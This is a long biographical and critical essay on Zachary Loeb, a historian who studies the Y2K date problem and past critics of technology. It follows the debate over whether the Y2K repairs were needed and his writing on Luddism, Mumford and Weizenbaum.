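# Zachary Loeb, historian of technology and of the Y2K computer problem

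## Loeb's training, academic posts and public role

Zachary Loeb is a historian of technology who works on disasters, especially those that computers have caused or might have caused. His main subject is the year 2000 problem (Y2K), the risk that computers storing years as two digits would fail or miscalculate when 1999 became 2000. He is an assistant professor in the history department at Purdue University in Indiana. Purdue's *History Directory* lists his fields as computing, cybersecurity, technology and disasters. He also writes for general readers, in magazines and on his blog LibrarianShipwreck.

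Loeb is a historian, not an AI researcher, but people who argue about AI often compare it to Y2K. In *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, the political blogger Egberto Willies (2026) granted that the bug was real but wrote that fear of it had set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations were now making money from fear of AI in the same way. Kenneth Smith (2026) made the comparison in the title of his piece, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. Both are opinion pieces and are evidence only that people are making the comparison.

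Calling something "the new Y2K" is reassuring only if the computers were never in much danger in 1999 and the fear was needless. Loeb thinks they were in danger, and that people heeded the warning and programmers repaired them in time. He made his own comparison between AI and Y2K in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. In it, he directs readers away from extinction scenarios and toward the place of AI in banking, telecommunications and other infrastructure.

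### Education

Loeb studied information and media before turning to the history of technology. He took a BA at Ithaca College in New York State, a master's degree in information studies at the University of Texas at Austin, and then an MA in media, culture and communication at New York University. In 2016 he began a doctorate in the history and sociology of science at the University of Pennsylvania. Jeffrey Yost, a historian at the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive and research centre for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, gives this account in *Zachary Loeb Named New Tomash Fellow*.

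The Texas degree came from an information school, or I-School. Many of these schools grew out of library schools. They teach students to organise, preserve and find information, whether in print or in databases, and their graduates run libraries and archives, manage records or design information systems.

Scholars trained in the history and sociology of science treat science, medicine and technology as things that people do at particular times and places, for reasons that are only partly technical. When they study a piece of engineering, they ask who chose the design, who paid for it, who bore the risk when it went wrong, and why the public trusted or feared it. The University of Pennsylvania's department teaches two undergraduate programmes, one on health and societies and one on science, technology and society (University of Pennsylvania, *News*). The department's range now includes AI.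 In August 2026 it opened a search for a *Tenured/Tenure-Track Position in the History of Computing, Data Science, or Artificial Intelligence* (University of Pennsylvania, 2026).

### The date fault

Loeb's doctoral research was on the Y2K problem, which arose from the way programmers stored dates. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year, recording 1950 as 50. This practice is called date truncation. Memory later became cheap, but by then two-digit years were standard, and programmers kept using them.

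Loeb uses the example of a person born in 1950. In 1999, a computer that stores full years subtracts 1950 from 1999 and gets the correct age, 49. A computer that stores only the last two digits of each year also gets 49, by subtracting 50 from 99. In 2000, the first computer subtracts 1950 from 2000 and gets 50, but the second subtracts 50 from 00 and gets minus 50.

The shortcut works within a century because the two missing 19s cancel out. When the later year begins with 20 and the earlier one with 19, the answer is 100 years too low. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Preparing for an Apocalypse*, the web version of an exhibit that the archivist Stephanie Crowe curated, explains that the computer would take the year 2000 for 1900. This gives the same result, since the computer would calculate the age of a person born in 1950 as −50 instead of 50.

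Loeb describes three things a computer might do with an age of minus 50. It might carry on, because not everything a computer does depends on dates. It might accept the number as accurate and store it, filling a database with errors. Or it might stop working altogether. Loeb says it was next to impossible to predict which of these would happen to a particular system.

Silent corruption is arguably the worst of these outcomes, because nobody sees it happen. Much of the period's business software was written in COBOL, a programming language in which a number field can lack a sign, so that it stores a negative number without the minus. Loeb's imaginary person would be recorded as 50, which happens to be right. Someone born in 1930 would be recorded as a believable 30 instead of 70, and a pension office working from that record might refuse to pay.

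This unpredictability was a large part of why the repair took so much work. An organisation could not assume that a system was safe because it did something unimportant, or because a similar system was fine. Its staff had to find the places where a program handled dates, fix the ones that would go wrong after 1999, and test the result. Programmers called this work remediation, and they had to do it by a fixed deadline.

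### Public history as a doctoral student

Loeb began to reach a wider audience well before he finished his doctorate. He wrote an essay on Y2K for *The Washington Post* at the event's twentieth anniversary, and in December 2020 CNN released *The Y2K Story*, an eight-part documentary series. Yost calls Loeb a key adviser to the series and an on-screen expert, and Loeb's department at the University of Pennsylvania described him as "a very visible talking head" in it.

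The series covered much more than the code. The episode list for *the Y2K Story* on TheTVDB, an online television database, includes instalments on the electrical grid, advertising for the new millennium, and the families and militia groups who stored survival kits. The fifth episode covers the shortage of American programmers, which led companies to hire from India's growing technology industry. The seventh covers the morning after, when most people decided Y2K had been a false alarm.

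CNN's promotional introduction (2020) called Y2K an existential threat that might have brought down civilisation, and credited the United States with boldly leading the work of prevention. That credit is a little odd given that the episode was about Indian programmers. Loeb's dissertation, as Yost quotes it, is more measured, describing Y2K as "a serious threat that was mitigated" by the people who worked on it. Loeb was an adviser and an interviewee, and there is no reason to read the network's promotional copy as his view.

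He also spoke to a more specialised audience as a guest on The Buzz with ACT-IAC, a podcast from an association that brings together American government technology officials and the companies that supply them. The episode began with the observation that the American public now remembers Y2K as a sort of hoax. The University of Pennsylvania noted that he appeared in *The Washington Post* again in September 2021, this time in its technology coverage.

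The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *2020 Graduate Student Teaching Awards* (2020) lists Loeb among ten winners of the Penn Prize for Excellence in Teaching by Graduate Students. The nominations come from students in the winners' own courses. Loeb was also one of fourteen graduate fellows of the university's Center for Teaching and Learning for 2020-21.

### The Tomash Fellowship and the doctorate

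The Charles Babbage Institute chose Loeb as its Erwin and Adelle Tomash Fellow for 2021-22. The fellowship supports a doctoral student writing a dissertation on the history of computing. The institute particularly appealed to Loeb because its archive holds two major collections on Y2K. He visited twice to work on them, according to Yost (2022), in *Loeb Delivers 2022 Tomash Fellow Lecture on Y2K History*.

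Loeb gave the lecture, "Counting Down to Zero Zero", online on April 6, 2022, to an audience of nearly fifty. In his abstract, in the Charles Babbage Institute's *2022 Tomash Fellow Zachary Loeb Lecture* (2022), he argues that people can joke about Y2K today only because others did not find it funny at the time. The same year, Johns Hopkins University Press published *Abstractions and Embodiments*, a collection of new work on the history of computing edited by Janet Abbate and Stephanie Dick. Loeb's chapter, "Waiting for Midnight", is about how people perceived the risk of Y2K, which many then called the millennium bug.

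Loeb received his PhD in 2023. His adviser was Adelheid Voskuhl, a historian of technology at the University of Pennsylvania, and he received support from the Charles Babbage Institute and the Andrea Mitchell Center for the Study of Democracy, among others. In his dissertation, *Approaching Midnight*, Loeb (2023) argues that Y2K exposed both how far society relied on complex computer systems and how fragile those systems were.

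### Purdue

Loeb was an assistant professor of history at Purdue University by July 2024, and still holds that title. That month, the university publicised an essay he had written for *Time*, prompted by the CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers around the world and grounded flights. Loeb opened with a list of warnings about snarled air travel and inaccessible bank accounts, then explained that they dated from before 2000 and concerned Y2K.

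Loeb received more requests around the twenty-fifth anniversary that winter. He wrote *What to Know About the Real Y2K Problem Before You Watch Y2K* for *Time* readers who were about to see a new horror comedy on the subject. In WEKU's *Y2K* (2024), he told the public radio host Juana Summers that people remember the hyperbolic warnings and then remember not much happening. Asked about his work more generally, he said, "Broadly speaking, I'm interested in the end of the world."

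He has used versions of that line elsewhere. The introduction to *Zachary Loeb on the History of the End of the World*, an interview with Lee Vinsel on the podcast Peoples & Things, has a fuller form, in which Loeb is interested in "the idea that humanity's romance with technology" may be leading to catastrophe. He studies who has held this idea, on what grounds, and what they did about it. This work doesn't require him to predict a catastrophe, and in his best-known case, the Y2K problem, the catastrophe did not arrive.

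Purdue University lists Loeb's research interests beyond Y2K as the history of cybersecurity, the social disruption caused by computer failures, and the lives and ideas of past critics of technology. It names two of them, Lewis Mumford and Joseph Weizenbaum. Mumford (1895-1990) was an American writer on cities and machines who came to fear large technological systems. Weizenbaum (1923-2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built ELIZA, an early program that conversed in typed English, and later became a sharp critic of his own field. Loeb's interest in Weizenbaum touched on AI some time before his 2026 essay.

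Two of Loeb's colleagues at Purdue work on related subjects. Ekaterina Babintseva, who took her doctorate in the same Pennsylvania department in 2020 and also has a chapter in *Abstractions and Embodiments*, is writing a book on Soviet and American teaching computers. Aaron Mendon-Plasek is writing a history of machine learning from the Second World War to the present. Both work on the history of AI more directly than Loeb does. Loeb contributes knowledge of Y2K, a large computing risk that governments and companies had to manage by a deadline and under public scrutiny.

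Loeb's book on Y2K is still in progress. Purdue University gives its tentative title as *Almost Midnight*, with a subtitle about Y2K and "the Race to Save the World". His dissertation's subtitle, *Y2K and the World As We Have Come to Know It*, didn't mention a race to save the world, and the addition gives more prominence to the people who did the repairs. In *Zachary Loeb*, a contributor page that accompanies his 2026 essay, the Social Science Research Council describes him as "currently completing" the book. Neither the Council nor Purdue names a publisher or a publication date, and the dissertation remains his fullest account of Y2K.

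## What Loeb argues about Y2K

In his dissertation, *Approaching Midnight*, Loeb argues against the popular memory of Y2K as a panic over nothing. The argument has four steps:

1. The date fault was real, and a great many computers had it.
2. Nobody could say in advance what it would do to a particular system, so people in the 1990s had good reason to be anxious.
3. Programmers, companies and officials put enormous effort into repairs, and the repairs prevented most of the harm.
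4. The episode showed Americans how much they relied on computers, and how fragile those computers were.

Hardly anyone doubts that the fault was real, but people disagree about whether the repairs prevented much harm. The rest of Loeb's argument depends on this, because if most computers would have kept working without repairs, they were less fragile than he thinks.

Loeb gives at least as much attention to dependence on computers as to the fault itself. When programmers began leaving the century out of dates, computers were large machines, mostly in government laboratories and universities. By the 1990s, as Loeb told *Time* readers, businesses were using them to process payrolls, track grocery stock and keep power plants working. Most people had no reason to think about this until Y2K, when, he writes, they came to recognise "that computer systems were holding up the sky".

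When Loeb talks about the end of the world, he often means the end of a familiar way of living. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that in every crisis people have had to face "the end of the world as they know it". The subtitle of his dissertation, *Y2K and the World As We Have Come to Know It*, plays on the same phrase, which the most pessimistic forecasters of the 1990s shortened to TEOTWAWKI.

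### Four groups and their fears

Loeb follows four groups of Americans who responded to the same fault but didn't all fear the same thing: computing professionals, congressional committees, the mass media and community preparedness groups. Yost reported that Loeb's Tomash lecture connected these differences to what each group thought of a computerised society. Loeb's chapter *Waiting for Midnight* (2022) appears in *Abstractions and Embodiments*, whose section on abstraction shows how the meanings of words that sound purely technical, such as "algorithm", "program" and "risk", reflect who holds power.

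The computing professionals were mostly afraid of running out of time. Many had known about the fault for years and assumed that someone would deal with it. The programmer Robert Bemer had warned about two-digit years in print in 1971, to little effect. In 1993 the trade magazine *Computerworld* ran Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000". In an oral history that Columbia Engineering published, de Jager recalled that the magazine chose the title and that he worked on Y2K full time from then until 2000.

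Some professionals called the Y2K problem a dragon, but they thought they could slay it with enough time and money. Loeb reads this sort of language as a call to action. Large computing projects tend to finish late, and this one had a fixed deadline. By 1998 most of the professionals were confident, and by the last months of 1999 they expected disruption no worse than a winter storm, though many still spent New Year's Eve at their desks.

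Members of Congress worried that the government would not be ready. In July 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton that someone had to analyse every line of computer code and that, without quick action, the computer could become "the curse of the age". Congress held its first Y2K hearing that year. Representative Stephen Horn later graded federal agencies on their progress, and the Senate set up a special committee.

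Loeb praised this work in his *Washington Post* essay, which also ran in The Minnesota Star Tribune as *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* (2019). He pointed out that the two parties cooperated closely even during an impeachment. They focused particularly on utilities, finance and health care, while a presidential council under John Koskinen coordinated efforts across the country. By late 1999 the senators still had some concerns, but they were praising the progress and warning the public about "sensationalists".

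Loeb criticises the press most harshly. In a 2024 interview with Juana Summers of NPR, the American public radio network, he said that people sitting at computers and fixing a problem are not very exciting, whereas the end of the world is. Writing in *Time*, he criticised the magazine's own coverage from January 1999. The cover read "The End of the World!?!" and showed computers raining from the sky, and the article inside was mostly about people preparing for the worst. A television film that year showed planes falling and nuclear plants melting down, and Y2K experts told *Computerworld* that it trivialised the problem. So public interest was growing just as the professionals were becoming less worried. About a year before the deadline, 59 per cent of respondents to a *Time* and CNN poll were somewhat or very concerned.

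Community groups prepared in case the repairs fell short. People now tend to remember the ones who expected disaster, but Loeb told NPR that he was more interested in groups that organised food banks and got to know their neighbours so that they could check on them. One group, the Center for Y2K and Society, whose papers are now in the Charles Babbage Institute's archive, brought together citizens who were convinced that the failures would be disastrous. *Distributing liability* (Mulvin, 2020), a history of the legal battles over Y2K, reports that the group still looked back on the preparations as a unique experience of collective action.

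### The condescension of hindsight

Loeb calls the popular view of Y2K "the condescension of hindsight", meaning that people treat it as little more than a techno-panic because they know how it ended. The phrase echoes the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote in 1963 that he wanted to rescue hand-loom weavers, Luddites and others from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Unlike Thompson's weavers, the programmers Loeb writes about succeeded, which is part of the reason they get so little credit.

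It is a mistake to judge a decision by information that arrived after it. An official in 1997 knew about the fault and had a fixed deadline, but could not test every connected system together. Mulvin thinks the Y2K problem was almost perfectly suited to producing anxiety, because it "combined a definite date with indefinite dangers".

Opinion turned quickly once the date had passed. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, collected some of the evidence in a working paper, *The Y2K scare* (2004). In one survey of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers, 63 per cent said that Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin also found that, of 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, more than 100 either used it as an example of an unfounded fear or referred to the boom in equipment spending and the slump that followed. The critic Louis Menand, whom Mulvin quotes, called Y2K a "nutty cocktail of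 digital overthink and Luddite millennialism".

On NPR, Juana Summers asked Loeb whether society could handle a similar threat today. He said it was possible, but that people often fail to respond well enough to serious crises. He added that if you do what needs to be done, "people will then remember it as being a joke". That could make the next crisis harder to prevent, since few people want to pay to fix a problem they don't take seriously. In *Life's A Glitch* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Real Life*, Loeb similarly argues that the lack of an apocalypse has obscured what Y2K could teach.

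But Loeb faces the same difficulty as the people he criticises. We would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed, so the quiet alone can't show whether they were necessary. Quiggin noticed that this made a full repair programme safe for an official to support, because the official could always credit the programme when nothing went wrong. A better test is to look at what happened to people who didn't do the repairs.

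### Were the repairs needed?

Many people raised this objection. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (2000) did so within a month of the deadline. She wrote that the "self-congratulatory answer", that people had been clever, fast and rich enough to stave off disaster, lost all credibility as midnight passed through Asia and Russia.

Quiggin (2005) set out the objection in full in *The Y2K scare*, the published version of his working paper. His strongest example is Italy. The Italian Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The warnings turned out to be unnecessary. Eastern Europeans had almost entirely ignored the problem, and they were fine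 too. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs reopened in January with few or no problems.

He also made an argument that people could have used before the deadline. Many organisations began their financial year 2000 during 1999, so their computers were already handling the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of all Y2K failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by that ratio none would be expected in 2000 either.

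Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", in which organisations would repair most programs after they went wrong, as they usually do with bugs. They would make repairs in advance only to "mission-critical" systems, which a business can't run without, especially those that have to work continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation system.

In the *Post* essay, Loeb writes that most estimates put American spending on Y2K at $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. Quiggin gives figures of A$12 billion for Australia, which he suspects is too high, and up to US$500 billion for the world. Gartner predicted worldwide repair costs of up to $600 billion, though Mulvin notes that the actual total may have been much lower.

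Loeb replied to the objection in the essay that The Minnesota Star Tribune reprinted. He argues that many other countries relied less on computers than the United States did, and that they could quickly use solutions that Americans had worked out and shared. He also points out that things did go wrong. There were hundreds of incidents, including problems at more than a dozen nuclear power plants, delays to millions of dollars of Medicare payments and trouble with a satellite intelligence system at the Department of Defense. He says programmers fixed these quickly because so many were on watch that night.

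Defenders of the repairs had made the points about other countries years before, and Quiggin had answered them. He wrote that computers were everywhere in Italy, even if Americans had more of them. He argued that countries with older machines should have had the worst trouble, because the fault was most common in old mainframe code. If safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, Italians could not have relied on American repairs. If they could, Australians should have done the same and saved their money.

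The point about Italy's computers is hard to refute, but the one about borrowing is weaker. An American company that repaired its own payroll program did not help a company in Milan. But when a supplier corrected software it sold worldwide, its customers abroad could install the correction too.

Italy is also a poor example of a country that did nothing. By Quiggin's own account, Italians worked on their critical systems, though most advocates of serious repairs thought this work was inadequate. They left their other systems alone. This is good evidence that a much smaller programme would have been enough, but poor evidence that none was needed. The lack of serious trouble in 1999 is also poor evidence that repairs were unnecessary, because large organisations had already repaired many of their most important systems by then.

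Quiggin's argument is more convincing for small businesses. Koskinen's council explained the lack of reported failures by saying that firms don't report problems they fix quickly. It pointed to surveys in which more than 70 per cent of companies had had Y2K glitches before the deadline, almost all of them unknown to the public. Quiggin replied that this was the fix-on-failure approach, and that it had worked.

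Waiting for a system to fail before repairing it doesn't always work, because someone has to notice the failure. Mulvin recounts that Y2K errors in a computer system at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield gave 154 pregnant women incorrect prenatal test results. At least two women had terminations because of the error. The system had kept producing results, so a repair team waiting for it to break down would have had nothing to respond to.

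Loeb and Quiggin disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, a blog post for the twenty-fifth anniversary, Quiggin wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind. But in the comments he agreed that the repairs were a success for large organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates. He objected to the work done elsewhere. In the 1990s he had sat on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports, where the recommended precautions even included checking the microwave ovens.

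Loeb accepts that nobody can say every cent was well spent. He writes that the $100 billion "still dwarfs the estimated cost of doing nothing", but he must mean that doing nothing would have cost far more. Read literally, the sentence means that the repairs cost far more than the failures would have, which is roughly what Quiggin believes. Loeb doesn't say whose estimate he is using, although a good estimate is the evidence his case most needs.

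Loeb quotes Koskinen, who told Congress in early 2000 that he didn't know anyone working on Y2K who thought they had not avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". These people knew the systems best, but they also had the most reason to believe that their work had been worthwhile.

Governments made little effort to find out. Quiggin complains that the Australian government accounted for its programme in 17 pages, and that neither it nor the American government weighed the costs against the benefits. A later National Research Council study examined one organisation, the US Air Force, at length. Its chapter "Technology Risk as a Socially Embedded Issue" (2007) calls Y2K "a massive meta-experiment", but hardly anyone recorded the results.

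The evidence supports a narrower claim than Loeb's. Repairs to critical systems in large organisations probably prevented serious harm, but much of the other spending may have been unnecessary. This is enough to show that the programmers weren't taking part in a hoax, but it gives less support to what Loeb says about fragility. Quiggin points out that engineers plan for computers to fail, so that the gates at a level crossing, for example, drop shut when they lose power. People got through the New Year with a great many systems unrepaired, so those systems were evidently sturdier than the experts had feared.

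### Mulvin and the question of who pays

Quiggin blames much of the unnecessary work on the fear of lawsuits. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for saving money but a lot of blame if something broke. American jurors had little sympathy for companies that ignored a known risk. Companies faced less legal danger in countries without a common-law tradition of such lawsuits, which Quiggin thinks helps explain why the alarm was mostly confined to the English-speaking world.

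Mulvin, a historian of media and computing at the London School of Economics, centres his history on liability. He begins with Produce Palace, a Michigan supermarket that sued the maker of its new cash registers in July 1997. The supermarket said the registers crashed for up to five hours when staff tried to process credit cards that expired after 1999. The manufacturer said it had no contract with the supermarket but paid $240,000 of a $250,000 settlement, and the installer paid the rest. By September 1998 customers and shareholders had filed at least sixteen Y2K lawsuits, and Gartner at one point predicted damages claims of up to $1 trillion.

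Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce asked Congress for protection from lawsuits, and Congress passed the Y2K Act in 1999. The Act gave companies ninety days to fix a Y2K fault and capped punitive damages against small companies. It also generally limited what each defendant had to pay to its share of the responsibility, suspending the usual rule that one defendant can be made to pay the whole judgment when the others can't. Trial lawyers and consumer advocates opposed the bill. Clinton promised to veto it but signed it on 20 July. Mulvin attributes much of this to politics, since both parties wanted the support of an increasingly rich technology industry.

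The trial lawyers argued that the threat of lawsuits made companies repair their systems. Quiggin largely agrees, but thinks the threat made them repair too much.

Mulvin and Loeb both reject the idea that Y2K was mere hysteria, and both have worked in the Charles Babbage Institute's archive. In *Embedded Dangers*, a 2017 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Mulvin presented the response as one of the greatest public efforts to teach people how to manage old code. But the two historians' accounts of cooperation differ. Loeb's *Post* essay describes government and businesses sharing their solutions freely and the parties working together. Mulvin describes some of the same people, in the same months, fighting over who would pay if the repairs failed.

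Mulvin is also more cautious than Loeb about what the repairs achieved. He writes that "we can never be certain what may have happened" without them. Loeb writes that the danger passed because experts recognised it and people in power listened to them.

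## Loeb's criticism of technology in essays and reviews

Many of Loeb's essays and reviews are about critics of technology whom the public ignored or mocked, whereas his history of Y2K is about a warning that people acted on. He thinks the critics' arguments apply to today's computers, and he tends to notice when a new book on technology doesn't use them.

Loeb publishes some of this criticism on his blog, LibrarianShipwreck. The blog was running by June 2014, when another blogger's post, *luddites revisited* (2014), quoted a passage from his piece "Who's Afraid of General Ludd?" In it, Loeb accuses technology firms of getting rich by "disrupting" the lives of less powerful people, and jokes that companies with so many new goods to sell have no interest in "the good". The passage is angrier than anything in his Y2K essays. He writes the blog as "The Luddbrarian", a blend of "Luddite" and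 "librarian". His author's note at boundary 2 online gives the pen name next to his real name and calls him "a writer, activist, librarian, and terrible accordion player".

Loeb writes long book reviews for the website of *Boundary 2*, an academic journal of literature and culture, including "Where We're Going, We'll Still Probably Need Roads", on Paris Marx's *Road to Nowhere*. The magazine *Real Life* published his Y2K essay "Life's A Glitch" and "The Magnificent Bribe", on Lewis Mumford.

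In much of this writing, Loeb complains that people criticise technology companies but not the technology itself. In a review of *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), a collection of essays on computing and its history, he wrote that it had become fairly safe to call Facebook a problem but was still much less acceptable to call computers one. He similarly wrote that people picture AI as gleaming terminators when they could be thinking about rows of servers.

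Loeb rejects the idea that computers are neutral tools that do harm only in the wrong hands. In a piece for boundary 2 online, he discussed the Facebook Files, leaked guidelines that told the company's moderators which violent or sexual posts to remove. The moderators often had only seconds to decide. Loeb expected Facebook to replace them with an algorithm if it could, and he argued that the algorithm would still apply values that people had programmed into it.

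### Luddism

The original Luddites were skilled textile workers in England in the 1810s, though most people now use the word as an insult for someone who questions new technology, or as a joke about their own old phone. In *Specters of Ludd*, a review of Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), Loeb stresses that the Luddites appealed to Parliament to protect their trades before they broke any machines. When the appeals failed, they targeted workshops whose owners had used new machines as an excuse to lower wages. The government sent in troops, and many captured Luddites were hanged or transported.

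For Loeb, a Luddite is someone who objects to particular machines because of what their owners are doing with them. In one letter, a writer signing as Ned Ludd demanded an end to "Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning machinery that harms the community. Loeb thinks this idea is as clear now as it was then. On his blog he has argued that if the Luddites had won, we would still have technology, but communities would have a say in decisions about it. This seems generous, because the Luddites were defending their own trades, and it isn't obvious that they would have given a say to the people who bought the cloth.

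Mueller wants to turn Marxists into Luddites and critics of technology into Marxists. He finds Luddism in many later struggles, including the wildcat strikes against automation after the Second World War, and counts many computer hackers as Luddites. Loeb admires the book but has doubts about counting hackers as Luddites. He suspects that many self-described Luddites will scoff at the idea that buying drugs on the dark web with bitcoin is Luddite.

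Loeb compares Mueller with Chellis Glendinning, who published "Notes Towards a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in 1990. Glendinning said that neo-Luddites were not against technology as such, but she called for dismantling several whole classes of it, including computers. Mueller is more cautious about dismantling technologies. Loeb thinks the neo-Luddites did more to reclaim the word "Luddite" than to build a movement, but he takes seriously their question of whether some technologies are impossible to reform.

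Loeb's most useful point is that a machine becomes very hard to resist once a whole society relies on it. The Luddites attacked machines that were still new, when people remembered how to work without them and nobody had yet got used to the cheap goods they produced. Loeb writes that people now find it easier to picture a world without capitalism than one without computers, and that many who would be glad to see capitalism go would miss their phones.

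The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that when a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know much about what it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. The Luddites were unusually well placed to judge a new technology because they could see their wages falling, while someone joining Facebook in its first years had much less evidence of its effects.

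Loeb leaves open whether computers can be reformed. He compares society to a train and asks whether the passengers need to switch tracks or get off. He thinks many writers on the left blame Silicon Valley for what it has done to computers so that their readers can go on believing in computers. But he doesn't explain how anyone would get off the train, and he admits that critics like himself rely on these machines and enjoy them.

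Turning off notifications or spending a day a week offline may help one person, but Loeb doesn't think it solves a social problem. He made a similar objection in his boundary 2 online review of Jack Linchuan Qiu's *Goodbye iSlave*, a book about the Chinese factory workers who assemble smartphones. Qiu praised the Fairphone, whose makers try to source minerals responsibly and pay a living wage. Loeb compared it to free-range eggs from a farmers' market, arguing that it was perhaps the more ethical purchase but still a purchase, when the law could require the same standards of the whole industry.

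Loeb also criticized Qiu in that review, though the two were on the same side. Qiu called both the factory workers and the people constantly on their phones "iSlaves". Loeb thought some of the comparisons with the Atlantic slave trade were exaggerated. He also worried that phone owners would use the word to excuse themselves by saying that they were exploited too.

### Mumford and the megatechnic bribe

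Lewis Mumford argued that people go along with technological systems that take control away from them because they get something in return. He called this the megatechnic bribe. Loeb gives his most detailed account of it in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, an essay for boundary 2.

In a 1964 essay, Mumford called small tools that their users control "democratic" and large centralised systems, including computers, nuclear bombs and space rockets, "authoritarian". He later developed this into the idea of the megamachine, a society whose officials, soldiers, scientists and businesses work together like the parts of one machine. He thought the first megamachines built the pyramids and had human beings as their parts. Ancient kings had dreamt of being able to watch everyone and destroy anyone, and twentieth-century governments had computers and nuclear weapons for these purposes.

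Mumford thought that people put up with this partly out of fear, but also because they believed that nobody could resist the megamachine and that it was good for them in the end. He called this belief the myth of the machine. The bribe makes the second part believable because people do get a share of the goods. In 1970, Mumford listed these as refrigerators, private cars, planes, telephones, televisions, washing machines and the computer. In return, people go along with the system and don't ask for anything it doesn't offer.

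The bribe works especially well because everyone is supposed to get a share, which can make an authoritarian system look democratic. Alternatives also disappear as people get used to the goods, until they could hardly refuse the bribe even if they wanted to. Mumford warned that once people accept the system, "no further choice remains".

In his Real Life essay, Loeb applies this idea to smartphones, social media and streaming. People joined Facebook because it made it easy to keep up with friends and family, and for many it has since become essential infrastructure. They were amazed by their first smartphones, and now going without one may be more a sign of privilege than owning one. In exchange, companies collect data on what people do. When a product disappoints, companies promise that a new one will fix the problems it caused. Loeb lists virtual reality headsets, self-driving cars and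 artificial intelligence among the new bribes.

Loeb adds a stage that he calls megatechnic blackmail. People accept a bribe because they hope to gain something. Later they learn what is wrong with the service, but stay because they fear what they would lose. Loeb draws on the media scholar José van Dijck, who wrote of social media that "the norm is stronger than the law", and on Sherry Turkle, who heard from young people about their fear of missing out. He also points out that new social networks have failed to challenge Facebook.

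Economists would describe much of this as a network effect: a service becomes more useful as more people join it, so leaving becomes harder. If all your friends are on Facebook, you have a reason to stay even if nobody at the company has threatened you. The word "blackmail" fits better when a company deliberately makes it hard to leave, but Loeb doesn't separate the two cases. TikTok's later success also suggests that the older networks had a weaker hold than he thought, at least on the young.

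The theory also leaves too little room for good uses of a bad system. Loeb writes that it makes no difference to the megamachine whether a president or an activist is using Twitter, because both become more immersed in it. But the difference matters a great deal to the activist. If every use of a computer strengthens the system, the theory can't help anyone decide which uses to encourage.

### Weizenbaum and the "techlash"

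Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist before he became a critic of computers. The best-known version of ELIZA, his chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary knew that the program understood nothing, but when he walked in on her using it, she reacted as though he had interrupted a private conversation. He had expected the program to fool people for a while, but he was disturbed by how willing they were to be fooled.

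Loeb revives this warning and two others from Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). One is that people should ask whether a computer ought to do a task, not only whether it can. Weizenbaum thought nobody knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should give them work that calls for wisdom. The other is that people who call a technology inevitable are excusing themselves from responsibility for it, and Weizenbaum wanted computer scientists to learn to say no.

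The warning about ELIZA is still relevant, since millions of people now confide in chatbots. The warning about wisdom is more open to dispute because it depends on what computers can do, and Weizenbaum doubted that they could ever be wise. Someone who thinks an AI system gives better advice than many people do would need another reason to keep it away from work that requires wisdom. Weizenbaum's point about responsibility may be one, because it applies even when the machine is good at the job.

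Loeb has studied Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford and places him in a community of critics, whereas historians often present him as a lone dissenter. Mumford read the whole manuscript of *Computer Power and Human Reason* and convinced Weizenbaum that people might listen to a scientist who said what humanists had been saying for ages. After the book came out, colleagues thanked Weizenbaum and told him they shared many of his concerns but had never said so in public. His early letters were hopeful, but he later became deeply discouraged.

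This history is the basis of Loeb's argument about the "techlash", a popular name for the turn in public opinion against large technology companies in the late 2010s. On the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he argued that the techlash is a story that suits Silicon Valley, in which everyone loved technology until a few companies misbehaved. That story leaves out decades of earlier criticism. If the problems are recent, the companies can apologise and carry on. But Mumford was warning about computerised surveillance in 1970, before Facebook's founder was born, so Facebook's bad management can't be the only problem.

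The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the early critics were right. People have long warned about technology, and some of their warnings were wrong. Some of the complaints of the 2010s were also new. They concerned specific things that companies had recently done, which a new regulation might well address.

### The review of *Road to Nowhere*

Loeb's review of Paris Marx's *Road to Nowhere* (2022) is a good example of how he works. Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, so Loeb was reviewing an ally. In the book, Marx examines Silicon Valley's plans for transport and finds that each leaves the main problem in place. Electric cars cut exhaust fumes, but manufacturers need copper, lithium and cobalt to build them, and cities remain full of cars. Uber promised to reduce traffic but added to it. Rental scooters wear out quickly and block the pavement.

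Loeb accepts nearly all of this. He particularly likes that Marx looks beyond Uber and Tesla to the car itself, and to the decades of policy that rebuilt American cities around it. He predicts that left-wing readers who enjoy the attacks on Elon Musk will be less happy to hear that electric cars aren't a solution either.

Loeb then asks for more history. Marx briefly discusses Jane Jacobs and Murray Bookchin but not Mumford, who wrote several books on technology and cities and won the National Book Award for *The City in History*. Loeb knows that readers expect this complaint from him, and says he risks becoming a caricature of himself as a reviewer. He concedes that it is unfair to criticise an author for a book they didn't write. But he thinks today's critics could learn a lot from "the history of technological criticism", including how people worried about cars and cities long before Silicon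 Valley.

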